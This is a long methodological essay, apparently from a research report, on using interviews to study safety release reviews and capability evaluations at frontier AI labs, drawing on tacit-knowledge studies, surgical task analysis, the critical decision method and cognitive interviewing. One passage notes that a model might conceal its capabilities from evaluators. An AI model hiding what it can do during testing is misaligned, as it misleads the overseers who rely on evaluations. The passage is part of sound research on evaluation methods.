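Jerolmack and Khan are most convincing about what usually happens and about hypothetical questions such as "Would you delay a launch over a failed test?", which resembles the question that misled researchers about employers. Their argument is weaker against an eyewitness account of a single decision. They accept that interviews can help reconstruct past events and practices that researchers can't observe, and a lab's review meeting is both. The main worry about such an account is that the witness may misremember.

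Lamont, Swidler and Pugh are most convincing about beliefs and justifications. If an engineer says "We'd never launch over an evaluator's objection", that is good evidence that the engineer thinks overruling an evaluator would be wrong. This belief is part of the lab's safety culture and worth knowing, but the statement is poor evidence that nobody has ever overruled one.

### Studies inside technology companies

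Researchers have used interviews to look for gaps between stated rules and actual practice at technology companies, mostly in work on "responsible AI", which covers fairness, transparency, privacy and similar concerns. Most of this evidence is about teams and products other than those that matter for frontier safety. For example, checking a bank's lending model for fairness is different work from testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

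Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners about how company structure affects responsible AI work. They mapped the structures that currently help or hinder it separately from the ones people hoped for. An interviewer at a lab could likewise ask about the real review and the ideal review separately. People who know they will be asked about the ideal review may be less likely to mix it into their description of the real one.

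*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) studied AI ethics workers and found that companies voice support for AI ethics without fully putting their policies into practice. The workers had little formal authority, so they relied on personal influence, often at high risk to themselves. Product launches took priority over their concerns, ethics was hard to measure, and frequent reorganisations meant that teams lost what they had learned.

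*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people from 13 companies, held between July and September 2023. It found that companies are rarely against responsible AI but often neglect it when other priorities compete. One interviewee said of their team's role, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." The team had decided that trying to stop products would get it ignored, but an outsider who read that a company's responsible-AI team reviews its products might assume that the team can stop one.

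Another of the 16 said their company was working on responsible AI but kept quiet about it because it feared criticism if the work became visible. So public statements can understate what a company does as well as overstate it.

Wang and colleagues recruited partly through their personal networks and were looking for what had persuaded companies to do more. The interviews are good evidence of the obstacles these 16 people had faced and the arguments that had worked for them, but they can't show how large the gap between stated rules and actual practice is at a typical company, let alone at a frontier lab.

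*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Studies from before 2023 mostly describe improvised work by a few enthusiasts, while later ones more often describe dedicated roles and routine testing. Staff had become more aware of responsible AI, but this didn't always make it a priority in their daily work. In finance, human resources and healthcare, some organisations had made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

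The progress may be real, but most of the evidence for it comes from asking people. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and question them during it. As companies publish more principles and run more training, employees learn which answers sound good. Interviews from 2019 and 2024 could therefore differ because practice improved, because employees got better at describing ideal practice, or both.

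*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) combined interviews with observation at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI processes. During 2023, the researchers interviewed staff and sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt disconnected from these processes and resisted them. If the researchers had only interviewed the governance team, they might have suggested improvements to the forms without learning that other teams didn't want to fill them in.

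Protecting interviewees' privacy can make it hard for readers to check a reported gap between rules and practice. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study from November, describes employers, job titles and technologies only in general terms because its field is so small that details could identify people.

### How an interview can reveal a gap

A gap between stated rules and actual practice can show up as a contradiction within one interview. When Swidler studied how Americans think about love, she asked for examples whenever people generalised, and sometimes challenged their reasoning more aggressively than textbooks recommend. She found that people held several conflicting views. Similarly, an engineer might say that nothing ships without a completed review, and later mention reading the last test results two days after a launch. The interviewer should ask about the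 discrepancy, because the late test may never have been part of the review.

The wording of a question can bring out such contradictions. Bernard and colleagues describe a study of Scottish Gaelic speakers by a researcher who already knew the community well. People overstated how much they used Gaelic when asked whom they spoke it with, and understated it when asked which topics they discussed in it. Some said they never discussed local affairs in Gaelic, though the researcher had heard them do so. An interviewer at a lab could ask who reads the evaluation results, and later ask what the engineer did on the day the last results arrived.

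A consistent account is weaker evidence than it seems. Lamont and Swidler warn that interviews encourage people to tell coherent stories, and that events recounted in hindsight look more orderly than they were.

Interviewers can also ask about exceptions directly. "Do you ever skip the review?" is likely to get a no. After establishing that waivers exist, an interviewer can ask a question that is easier to answer, such as "When did you last get a waiver, and who approved it?" Detailed questions about one past incident also leave less room for reciting the rule. Once exceptions have been normalised, though, staff may no longer recognise them as exceptions. Interviewers can then ask long-serving employees what would have stopped a launch two years ago, and recent hires what surprised them about their first launch. A new evaluator from a stricter team may quickly notice something that colleagues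 no longer see.

Accounts from people in different positions can be useful even when they agree, depending on what they agree about. Bernard and colleagues reason that when people independently give the same answer, the answer comes from either a shared norm or a shared experience. If a policy writer, an evaluator and a product manager all say that the evaluators approve a model before launch, they may all be repeating the policy. If all three mention that the cybersecurity tests ran out of time in June, they are probably remembering what happened, since that isn't in any policy. They could also have heard the same rumour, but dated records might show which it was.

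Disagreement between interviewees can reveal a gap between rules and practice that no record would show. Suppose the product manager says any evaluator could have stopped the June launch, and the evaluators say they would never have tried. Both could be describing their own beliefs accurately. The company would then have a safeguard that its managers rely on but its evaluators don't expect to use.

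## Tacit knowledge in safety work

Even an honest account of a release review can leave out tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which most people can pick out from a thousand others without being able to say how.

How much people can tell also depends on how they are asked. Polanyi noted that police got witnesses to convey much more about a face by letting them choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Even then, the witnesses couldn't explain how they knew which features matched.

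### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades studying physicists at work, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, think it too obvious to mention, or don't realise that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is a skill of the body and brain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living or working in that group. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which requires a sense of what drivers expect, and this differs from city to city.

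An interview can in principle draw out most relational knowledge if the interviewer asks the right question. It can't teach a somatic skill, but the interviewee can say that they have it, when they use it and what they look at. Collective knowledge is harder to learn from an interview, because a member can describe some of the group's customs, but an outsider can't tell from that description how the group would handle a new case.

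### Lasers and sapphire

In the early 1970s Collins interviewed British scientists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser developed by a Canadian defence laboratory. *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that nobody succeeded using written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had personal contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Talking to someone who knew about the laser but hadn't built one wasn't enough. A policy manager who has read every evaluation report but never run an evaluation may be a similarly poor source on how evaluators judge results.

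A later case shows in more detail what the written instructions leave out. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) followed physicists who wanted to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values roughly eight times higher than anyone else could get. A Glasgow University group matched these values in the summer of 1999, with help from a visitor from Moscow whom Collins calls Checkhov.

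Some of what the Glasgow group learned was easy to state once they had seen it. They had been pumping air out of the apparatus for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved that time, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for trial runs. Collins calls this "mismatched salience", where the expert doesn't realise the other person needs to be told something and the other person doesn't know to ask.

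Other parts were harder to describe. The thread that held the crystal needed a little grease, and a Glasgow scientist told Collins that "there's a feel for what's enough". Checkhov sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose. The group's leader thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in one morning, whereas Checkhov would make tiny changes for days before believing a result.

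Collins used both interviews and observation, and sometimes pressed people on answers that seemed to rest on feeling alone. The Glasgow leader said that after working with someone for a week, you either trust them or you don't. When Collins asked how he had reached that conclusion about Checkhov, the leader recalled that when Checkhov warned that a change would make the result worse, it did. Another person can assess that evidence, which came out only because Collins didn't accept the first answer.

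### Interviews with nuclear weapons designers

Collins could watch the skill he was asking about, but the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had to rely much more on interviews for their 1995 study of nuclear weapons designers (also a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*). In semi-structured interviews, they asked nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories how designers worked and what kinds of knowledge they relied on. The two sociologists had no security clearance, discussed only unclassified matters and didn't ask about the features of any particular weapon.

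The designers said that theory and computer models never settled everything, and that the rest was "judgment", a feel for what would work and which parts of a model to trust. One had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but couldn't, because "It's too dynamic." Interviewees said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Younger designers learned partly by asking experienced colleagues to review their results.

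MacKenzie and Spinardi learned from the interviews that the designers' judgement existed, who had it, how people acquired it and where the work depended on it, though they didn't gain that judgement themselves. People can often report such facts about a skill even when they can't describe the skill. Similarly, an evaluator who can't say why a test result looked wrong can probably say how often they get that feeling, whom they tell and whether it has ever delayed a launch. They could answer much of this without revealing test results, although a cautious employer might still object.

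MacKenzie and Spinardi warned against taking the testimony at face value. Some of it came from people who were campaigning against a ban on nuclear testing, and designers whose jobs were under threat had reason to call their judgement indispensable. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore also examined how the skill had spread, and found that groups with detailed documents from an earlier programme still had to work out a great deal again. Evaluators at AI labs could have a similar motive to stress their experience, especially if their employer plans to give more of the testing to AI.

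### How well people report their own thinking

The best-known critique of people's ability to explain their own judgements is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

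For some of their experiments, Nisbett and Wilson also asked people who hadn't taken part to guess what would have influenced the participants. The guesses closely matched the participants' own explanations. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory that anyone in their culture could have supplied.

The stockings study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, point out that people may have examined the pairs from left to right, found no difference and settled on the last one. If so, they were right to deny that they chose it for its position. But the comparison with outsiders' guesses is useful for interviews at a lab. If an evaluator says they delayed a launch because the test scores were inconsistent, and a colleague who knows nothing about the case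 guesses the same reason, the evaluator may be reporting what happened or supplying the usual explanation.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of verbal reports depends on what researchers ask and when. People can report thoughts they were paying attention to if they speak during the task or immediately afterwards. They do much worse when asked to explain their reasons, because they have to infer something they may never have noticed.

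Asking people to explain their thinking can also change it. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. People who only said their thoughts aloud performed about as well as people who worked in silence, but those who also had to explain what they were doing tended to do better.

Most interviews about a release review fail Ericsson and Simon's conditions, because they take place weeks or months later and ask for reasons. Asking "What did you look at first?" is safer than asking "Why did you think the result was wrong?" The theory also predicts that experts will have trouble describing routine work, because the steps of a task become automatic with practice and no longer pass through their attention. An evaluator with five years' experience may therefore describe a routine check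 less fully than someone who learned it last month.

### How much experts leave out

Researchers have tried to count the steps that surgeons leave out when they teach. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck. They compared what each expert said with a list of 46 steps compiled from detailed interviews with the same three experts and three other surgeons.

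On average, the experts left out 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the five decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. The decisions are the closest parallel to a release review, and the experts omitted them at least as often as the knowledge items or the actions. With only three experts and five decisions, though, the 73% is a rough estimate.

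The list of 46 steps is also an imperfect standard. It would miss any step that all six surgeons forgot, which would make the omission rate too low. But some surgeons may leave out a step because they don't use it or because they expect students to know it already, and counting that as an omission makes the rate too high.

Chao and Salvendy found similar gaps among expert programmers in *Percentage of Procedural Knowledge Acquired as a Function of the Number of Experts* (1994). One programmer's explanation covered about 41% of the steps used to diagnose a fault, 53% of those used to fix it and 29% of those used to interpret a program. Combining the explanations of six programmers raised the figures to 87%, 88% and 62%.

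Interviewing several people about the same task helps a lot, but less than it would if their omissions were unrelated. Six explanations that each covered a random 29% of the steps would together cover $1 - 0.71^6$, or about 87%. The six programmers together reached only 62% for interpretation, probably because they tended to leave out the same steps. If evaluators at a lab all learned the job from the same colleagues, their accounts could also have the same gaps.

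Nobody seems to have run a study like this on evaluators at AI labs. The surgical and programming figures are a reason to expect large omissions from evaluators too, but they shouldn't be used to correct an evaluator's account, for instance by assuming it covers half the steps.

### Three judgements in AI safety work

Suppose an evaluator senses that something is wrong with a low score on a hacking test. Part of this knowledge is relational, meaning that the evaluator could put it into words but hasn't. They may have noticed that many of the model's attempts ended early, or that two runs gave suspiciously similar answers, and not thought it worth writing down. An interviewer who asks about that particular result may well hear this. The ability to spot the problem quickly among hundreds of records is closer to a somatic skill, since someone who has only read a description of the warning signs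 won't be able to do it as fast as an experienced person.

Elicitation is evaluators' term for drawing out a model's capabilities, and judging when they have done enough of it resembles the sapphire measurement. Collins notes that mistakes in that experiment were far more likely to make the reading too low than too high. Capability tests often have the same bias, because a model with poor instructions or missing tools will seem less capable than it is. An evaluator who stops too early can therefore report in good faith that a model is safe. A model might also conceal what it can do, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* mentions, and an evaluator might not discover this however long they persist with ordinary methods.

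"Enough" is hard to define, but evaluators can report the effort behind a result. Collins suggests that scientists publish how difficult a measurement was. His invented example is a team that needed 17 months and about 165 runs to get its first result, and now needs about seven runs for each new sample. An evaluator could say how many set-ups they tried, how long they spent and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. Other evaluators could use these details to question the evaluator's judgement, even though the details don't convey the judgement itself.

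Part of this judgement is also collective, because people learn from colleagues how much testing counts as thorough. If everyone at a lab stops after two weeks, an evaluator may regard two weeks as obviously enough and never mention the limit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, covers how to identify which training runs need fuller evaluation and what testing timelines are realistic. Even with such a guide, staff still have to decide whether a particular run is unusual enough to need more time.

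Knowing whose objection will stop a release is mostly collective knowledge, and outsiders can learn little of it from published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto, and that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions such as pausing development. Staff may still know that launches wait whenever a particular researcher is worried, even though that researcher has no formal power to delay them.

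An interviewee can easily name that researcher, so this part of the knowledge is unspoken but easy to state. Interviewees would find it much harder to convey how staff would judge a new situation, for example whether the same objection would count if a competitor had just released a stronger model. Colleagues may each have a good sense of this and still disagree when asked, because they are predicting what the group would do, and the group may have no settled practice.

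### NVIDIA's interviews with its engineers

In NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) write that formal evaluations give the company numbers, while reviewing its models and interviewing its engineers also reveal "developers' intuitive understandings", early signs of danger and how teams handle safety internally. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes NVIDIA's document among twelve published frontier safety policies, although NVIDIA says there that it isn't currently developing frontier models.

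The framework includes no results to support the claim. It omits how many engineers NVIDIA has interviewed, who interviewed them, and whether an interview has ever revealed a risk that the tests missed. It cites a paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues on semi-structured interviews. A related paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024), proposes that a US government agency regularly interview staff at frontier AI companies, and notes that nuclear security and aviation have similar interviews. The comparison is a reasonable argument for trying the method, but experience in those industries can't show that NVIDIA's interviews work.

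NVIDIA's high score for risk culture doesn't show that anyone learned anything from interviews. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and acknowledges that companies may not do what their documents describe. NVIDIA could therefore get credit simply for having a policy that provides for interviews.

The claim about intuitive understanding is the more plausible part. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews revealed a good deal about designers' judgement, and interviews with engineers could do the same. It is harder to show that engineers' worries are early warnings, because if engineers worry about every model, some of their worries will come true even if their intuition is useless. NVIDIA would need to record the worries before testing finished, then count those that proved justified, those that didn't,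 and the serious problems nobody had mentioned.

Engineers' intuition is also probably better on some subjects than others. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert judgement, argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains reliable cues and people have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. An evaluator who suspects a broken test can check it the same afternoon and will gradually learn which suspicions are worth following. Someone who senses that a model is safe to release gets much weaker feedback, since a launch without an accident may only mean that nobody has yet tried to misuse the model. New models may also behave differently from the ones staff learned on.

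### How much the interviewer needs to know

Interviewers can miss an omission because they don't know what a complete answer would include. Suppose an evaluator says, "We ran the hacking tests and the score was low." A newcomer might accept this, while an interviewer who knows the field would notice that the evaluator hasn't said whether the model had the right tools, how many attempts it got, or whether the team tested the version the company released.

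People can learn to talk about safety tests as practitioners do without being able to run them. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), distinguish the expertise needed to do a job from "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about the job as its practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with specialists, and may never do the work themselves.

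Collins tested his own interactional expertise in gravitational wave physics. A physicist in the field wrote seven questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered. Nine researchers compared the two sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The questions didn't require calculation, and Collins had been talking to these physicists for some thirty years, so the test shows that such fluency is possible but not that an interviewer can acquire it quickly.

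An interviewer who studies release reviews probably needs much less. They can notice a missing step if they know roughly what a full account of such a review would contain. They could start with a list of decisions, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, and notice when an evaluator never says how the team chose which training runs to examine. But written lists leave out the same sorts of things as the laser papers did. Long conversations with several evaluators, or a day watching one work, would help the interviewer recognise when an answer makes the work sound simpler than it is.

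Familiarity with the field takes time to acquire, and it can also make interviewers miss things. A fluent interviewer who hears "We did the usual elicitation" may assume the usual steps and never ask which ones the team carried out. They may also stop noticing customs that everyone in the field takes for granted. Collins compares this to anthropology, where members of a community can't describe what they take for granted, but an outsider can make it noticeable. A newcomer might ask why the tests always last two weeks, a question a specialist would be embarrassed to ask.

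Working closely with people can also make their claims more convincing before there is independent proof. After a week in each other's laboratories, the Glasgow physicists trusted the Russian results, although they had never seen a high reading themselves. They then spent three weeks failing to get one from a crystal that Checkhov had left. When they told him, he replied that, according to his notebooks, this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. They still trusted the Russian results, which measurements in 1999 confirmed.

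Collins remarks that the same sequence of events would almost count as disproof of a paranormal claim. The physicists had better reason to be patient, because the result broke no known law and errors tended to produce low readings. An interviewer who has come to admire a lab's evaluators may have no such reason to accept their explanation of a missing test. A research team can keep some distance by sending two interviewers, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues did for their red-teaming study, and by choosing one who knows the field well and one who doesn't. The specialist can follow up on technical gaps, and the newcomer can ask what "the usual elicitation" means.

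## What follow-up questions can recover

An interviewer who hears "the usual elicitation" can probe by asking what it involved. *AInterviewer* points out that an interview guide can only give examples of probes, because they depend on what the person has just said. Some probes get people to report things they had left out, but others mostly get them to agree with the interviewer.

### Kinds of probe

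Suppose an engineer says, "The June model went through its review." An interviewer could follow up in several ways.

| What the probe asks for | Example | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Which tests had you finished by then? | Facts the engineer thought too minor to mention |
| Example | Which review do you remember best? | One event in place of a general rule |
| Sequence | What happened after you sent the results? | Missing steps, and their order |
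| Reason | What made that seem acceptable? | The justification the engineer would give now |
| Contrast | How did June differ from March? | Changes that the engineer has stopped noticing |
| Exception | When did a launch last go differently? | Departures from the rule |
| Source of knowledge | Were you there, or did you hear about it later? | Whether the account is first-hand |

Guven and colleagues' guide for interviewing students moved from concrete experiences to feelings and then to general reflections, an order commonly recommended in qualitative research. The same order suits interviews about a release review. An engineer who starts by explaining why the June launch was acceptable may then remember it in a way that fits the explanation, so it is safer to ask about the events first.

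A researcher who doesn't ask interviewees how they know something can easily mistake office gossip for firsthand accounts. The question rarely produces a quotable answer, though, and it can sound like a challenge.

### Neutral and leading versions

A neutral follow-up question about one part of the review would be "What happened with the cybersecurity test?" A leading version would be "Did they cut the cybersecurity test short to make the launch date?" The leading version already contains the claim that someone shortened the test and the reason for it. An engineer who says yes may remember both, remember only the shortening, or just not want to argue.

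Many probes fall between these two. "How long did the test run?" chooses the topic but doesn't hint at the answer. "Why did the test end early?" assumes that it did, but leaves the reason open. That assumption does little harm if the interviewer has seen a log confirming it, but if the interviewer is guessing, the engineer may go along with the guess.

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, measured how readily people accept a chatbot's interpretation of their answers. They randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to a web survey with no probes, with confirmation probes, or with probes that mostly asked for elaboration. In the confirmation group, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the person whether it was right. When people explained their view of the economy, they accepted 96% of the categories the chatbot proposed for their reasons.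 Human coders who checked a sample of the answers agreed with only 67%. People also chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it applied to 10% to 40% of answers, depending on the question.

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes. Part of the gap could come from people knowing what they meant better than a coder does. Either way, a yes to "So the review was basically a formality?" is weak evidence, even though the interviewer may feel they are only checking their understanding. The interviewer would learn more by asking the engineer to describe what the review changed.

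### The critical incident technique

The psychologist John Flanagan developed the critical incident technique from wartime research on American aircrews and described it in a 1954 paper. An incident is "critical" if someone's behaviour was especially effective or ineffective for the purpose of the work. Flanagan concentrated on extremes because he thought people could identify them more accurately than ordinary behaviour (quoted in *Critical Incidents*, the University of Warwick's 2013 guide to the technique).

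The researcher first defines the aim of the work being studied, since nobody can judge whether an action was effective without knowing that aim. For a release review, the aim might be to find a model's serious risks before launch and act on them. The researcher then decides which incidents qualify and who could have seen them, such as evaluators who took part in a review during the past year.

Next, the interviewer collects the incidents. They might say, "Think of the last time a review changed what happened to a model," then ask what led up to it, what people did and what resulted. They would also ask about a time when a review should have changed something but didn't. Finally, the researcher sorts the incidents from all the interviews into types of effective and ineffective behaviour, and reports them along with the limits of the sample.

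*Critical Incident Technique*, from the US government's healthcare research agency, AHRQ, gives a shorter procedure that begins with choosing the incident. The interviewer then asks what the interviewee and their peers decided and did, and why. An engineer can often describe what a colleague did but usually has to guess why.

Such incidents show how reviews succeed and fail, but not how often, because the interviewer asked for unusual cases. Asking for the most recent case instead of the most memorable one helps a little. The technique may also miss exceptions that have become normal. NASA's engineers, for example, wouldn't have picked a flight with damaged O-rings as an extreme incident in 1985.

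Flanagan also thought that full and precise details usually meant an incident report was accurate. One reason to doubt this is that the restaurant customers described the music in more detail when there had been none. Detail is useful mainly because the researcher can check it.

### The critical decision method

Flanagan's technique collects many incidents briefly, whereas the critical decision method spends a whole interview on one. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* traces it to 1988, when Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco were studying officers who direct crews at fires, for the US Army Research Institute. The interviewer goes through one unusual event several times, in what Klein calls "multiple sweeps". With an evaluator who once delayed a launch, the sweeps might go like this:

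1. The interviewer asks for an event in which the evaluator's own judgement made a difference, and listens to the whole story without interrupting. The evaluator says they held up a launch because the model's score on a hacking test seemed too low.
2. The interviewer tells the story back and builds a timeline, which the evaluator corrects. They mark the points where the evaluator could have acted differently, such as on first seeing the score and on deciding to tell a manager.
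3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the evaluator noticed, what they were trying to achieve, what else they considered and whether the situation reminded them of an earlier one.
4. The interviewer changes the facts. Would the evaluator have worried if the score had been ten points higher? What would a new colleague have missed?

The timeline is the easiest part for an outsider to compare with records. Answers to the "what if" questions show which facts the evaluator thinks mattered, but they are poor evidence of what the evaluator would do, for the same reason that employers' survey answers didn't predict whom they called back.

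The method introduces a bias when a researcher wants to know how well reviews work. People asked for an event in which their judgement made a difference will tend to choose one in which they were right. A researcher who studied a lab only through such interviews would hear a lot about problems that evaluators caught and little about those they missed. If there is time, the interviewer can correct for this by asking for a second event that the evaluator would now handle differently.

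The method can also be used outside emergencies. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes and critiques its use with programmers expert at debugging complex computer systems. Their work is fairly similar to that of many lab staff.

### What the neonatal nurses knew

The best-known result of the critical decision method comes from Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter, who in 1993 published a study of 17 experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care. Each nurse first described, in their own words, an incident in which they thought their judgement had affected an infant's health. The interviewer then asked follow-up questions about what they had noticed. In their first accounts, the nurses often left out the signs they had relied on or described them vaguely. With the follow-up questions, the researchers compiled 70 cues that nurses had used to recognise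 infections, 25 of which didn't appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time.

The related study *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995) shows why such cues are hard to write down. It concerns a bowel disease that kills between 20% and 40% of the infants who get it. Its early signs look like those of an immature digestive system, and a change that means little by itself can be a warning when it occurs with others. Similarly, an evaluator may find a test result suspicious because some attempts ended early and two answers were very similar, though neither sign is remarkable by itself.

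The nurse study shows that probing can recover knowledge that is missing from the literature, and it comes closest to demonstrating that NVIDIA's interviews with engineers could work. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the particular probes. The free account always came first, so some of the additional cues might have emerged if the interviewer had only asked the nurses to keep talking. The interviews also don't establish that the 25 cues predict infection. According to the grant summary on Grantome, a research database, the researchers planned to have experienced and novice nurses judge the validity and usefulness of the resulting profile. That would help, but experienced nurses could share a mistaken belief, and only infants' medical records could rule this out.

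### The cognitive interview

The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help police get more information from witnesses. The interviewer puts the witness at ease and lets them do most of the talking. The witness first thinks back to what they could see and hear and how they felt. They then report everything they remember, even if it is incomplete or seems trivial. After that, they may tell the story in a different order, often backwards, or describe what someone else present would have seen.

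An interviewer could first ask an engineer where they were sitting when the test results arrived and who messaged them first. The interviewer could then ask the engineer to recount events in reverse order, starting from the launch announcement. People who can't remember an event tend to fill the gap with what usually happens, which is harder to do in reverse because they are used to thinking of those events in forward order. Asking the engineer to describe the event from another person's position seems less suitable for a release review, because an engineer who imagines what the head of the review group saw may produce a guess that sounds like a memory.

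Psychologists have tested the cognitive interview far more thoroughly than the other two methods. They usually show people a film or a staged event, so they know which details are correct. One meta-analysis combined 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Compared with a control interview, the cognitive interview raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect, and the number of incorrect details by 0.28. In cognitive interviews, 85% of details were correct, compared with 82% in standard interviews.

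The cognitive interviews therefore produced more information of about the same accuracy. At those rates, a standard interview that yielded 50 details would give 41 correct and 9 wrong, while a cognitive interview that yielded 80 would give 68 correct and 12 wrong. The researcher would have 27 more correct details, but also three more mistakes to find.

Horry and colleagues (2020) discuss a likely cause in their meta-analysis of the self-administered interview, a version that witnesses complete on their own. Correct and incorrect details typically increase together, so witnesses may be reporting things they are less sure of, including some they would otherwise have left out. An interviewer who asks an engineer to report everything should therefore also ask which parts the engineer is sure of, and mark the uncertain ones in the transcript.

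The accuracy rates from experiments using films don't apply to interviews at labs. Participants in those experiments have no employer to protect, and researchers usually question them much sooner after the film than an outsider could question lab staff after a launch.

### More questions or more people

Few lab staff will talk, so it matters whether longer interviews can make up for a small sample. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, examined 28 sets of interviews (1,147 interviews in total) in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits, scary things or the qualities of a good team leader. They called an item salient if at least 20% of a sample of 20 people mentioned it. The first ten interviews captured 95% of the salient items with full lists, but only 53% when the researchers kept just each person's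 first three answers.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because it largely follows from the definition. An item that exactly four of the 20 people mentioned can be missing from the first ten lists only if all four people were in the second ten. If the order is random, the chance of that is

$$\binom{10}{4}\bigg/\binom{20}{4} \approx 4\%.$$

So the full lists were almost bound to capture about 95% of the salient items. The more informative result is how many items were lost when the researchers cut each person's list to three answers. Even that doesn't test probing, because they cut the lists afterwards and nobody conducted a brief interview.

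The loss also depended on the number of salient items. One set of interviews about the qualities of a good leader had only four, and three answers from each of ten people covered them all. Another set, about racial and ethnic groups, had 52, and the short lists captured 19% of them. If staff shorten reviews for four main reasons, brief interviews with ten people will probably reveal them all, but if there are dozens of reasons, the interviewer will have to keep asking "What else?"

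Interviewers can get fuller answers by repeating what a person has said so far and asking for more. Weller and colleagues cite research in which this increased the number of items by about 50%. An interviewer could say, "You've mentioned the late build and the broken server. What else has held up a review?"

Shallow interviews can also make a study look complete when it isn't. Weller and colleagues estimated how many interviews it would take before another person added less than one new item on average. The median was 75 interviews with each person's full list, but 16 with three answers per person. A researcher who stops because new interviews add nothing may have found everything, or may have asked too few follow-up questions.

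Two long lists can even suggest how much is still missing. Weller and colleagues give the example of one person who names 15 illnesses and another who names 31, with five in common. The estimated total is

$$\frac{15 \times 31}{5} = 93.$$

If two engineers separately list launches with unfinished tests, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many launches both left out. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from how many animals they catch twice. If the engineers listed six and eight launches, and four appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 12 in total. Between them they would have named ten, so about two would be missing. The calculation assumes that each launch is equally easy to remember. If both engineers recalled the most dramatic ones, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

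### Trials of automated probing

Chatbots make it easier to test the effect of follow-up questions, because researchers can randomly assign people to interviews with or without them. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, the chatbot asked at most one follow-up per question. When it asked people to elaborate on their opinions, they gave more specific answers and more reasons. But the added words resembled those other people already used, and the researchers found little sign of new ideas. One request for more detail seems to get people to explain the answer they already gave.

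Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, allowed much more probing. They asked American homeowners about buying windows and doors, randomly assigning 139 to an AI that asked follow-up questions and 154 to a fixed set of questions. Professional human interviewers spoke with another 24 people, who were recruited separately. People spoke for an average of 8.1 minutes with the AI, 4.3 with fixed questions and 11.3 with a human.

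The researchers then counted the different customer needs that came up, such as confidence in the installers. Twenty-four interviews of each kind produced about 112 needs with the AI, 109 with humans and 76 with fixed questions. On this measure, follow-up questions increased the number of needs found by nearly half, whether a person or a machine asked them. In one short part of the interview, the AI found no more themes than fixed questions did, but that part had only three themes and nearly everyone mentioned all of them.

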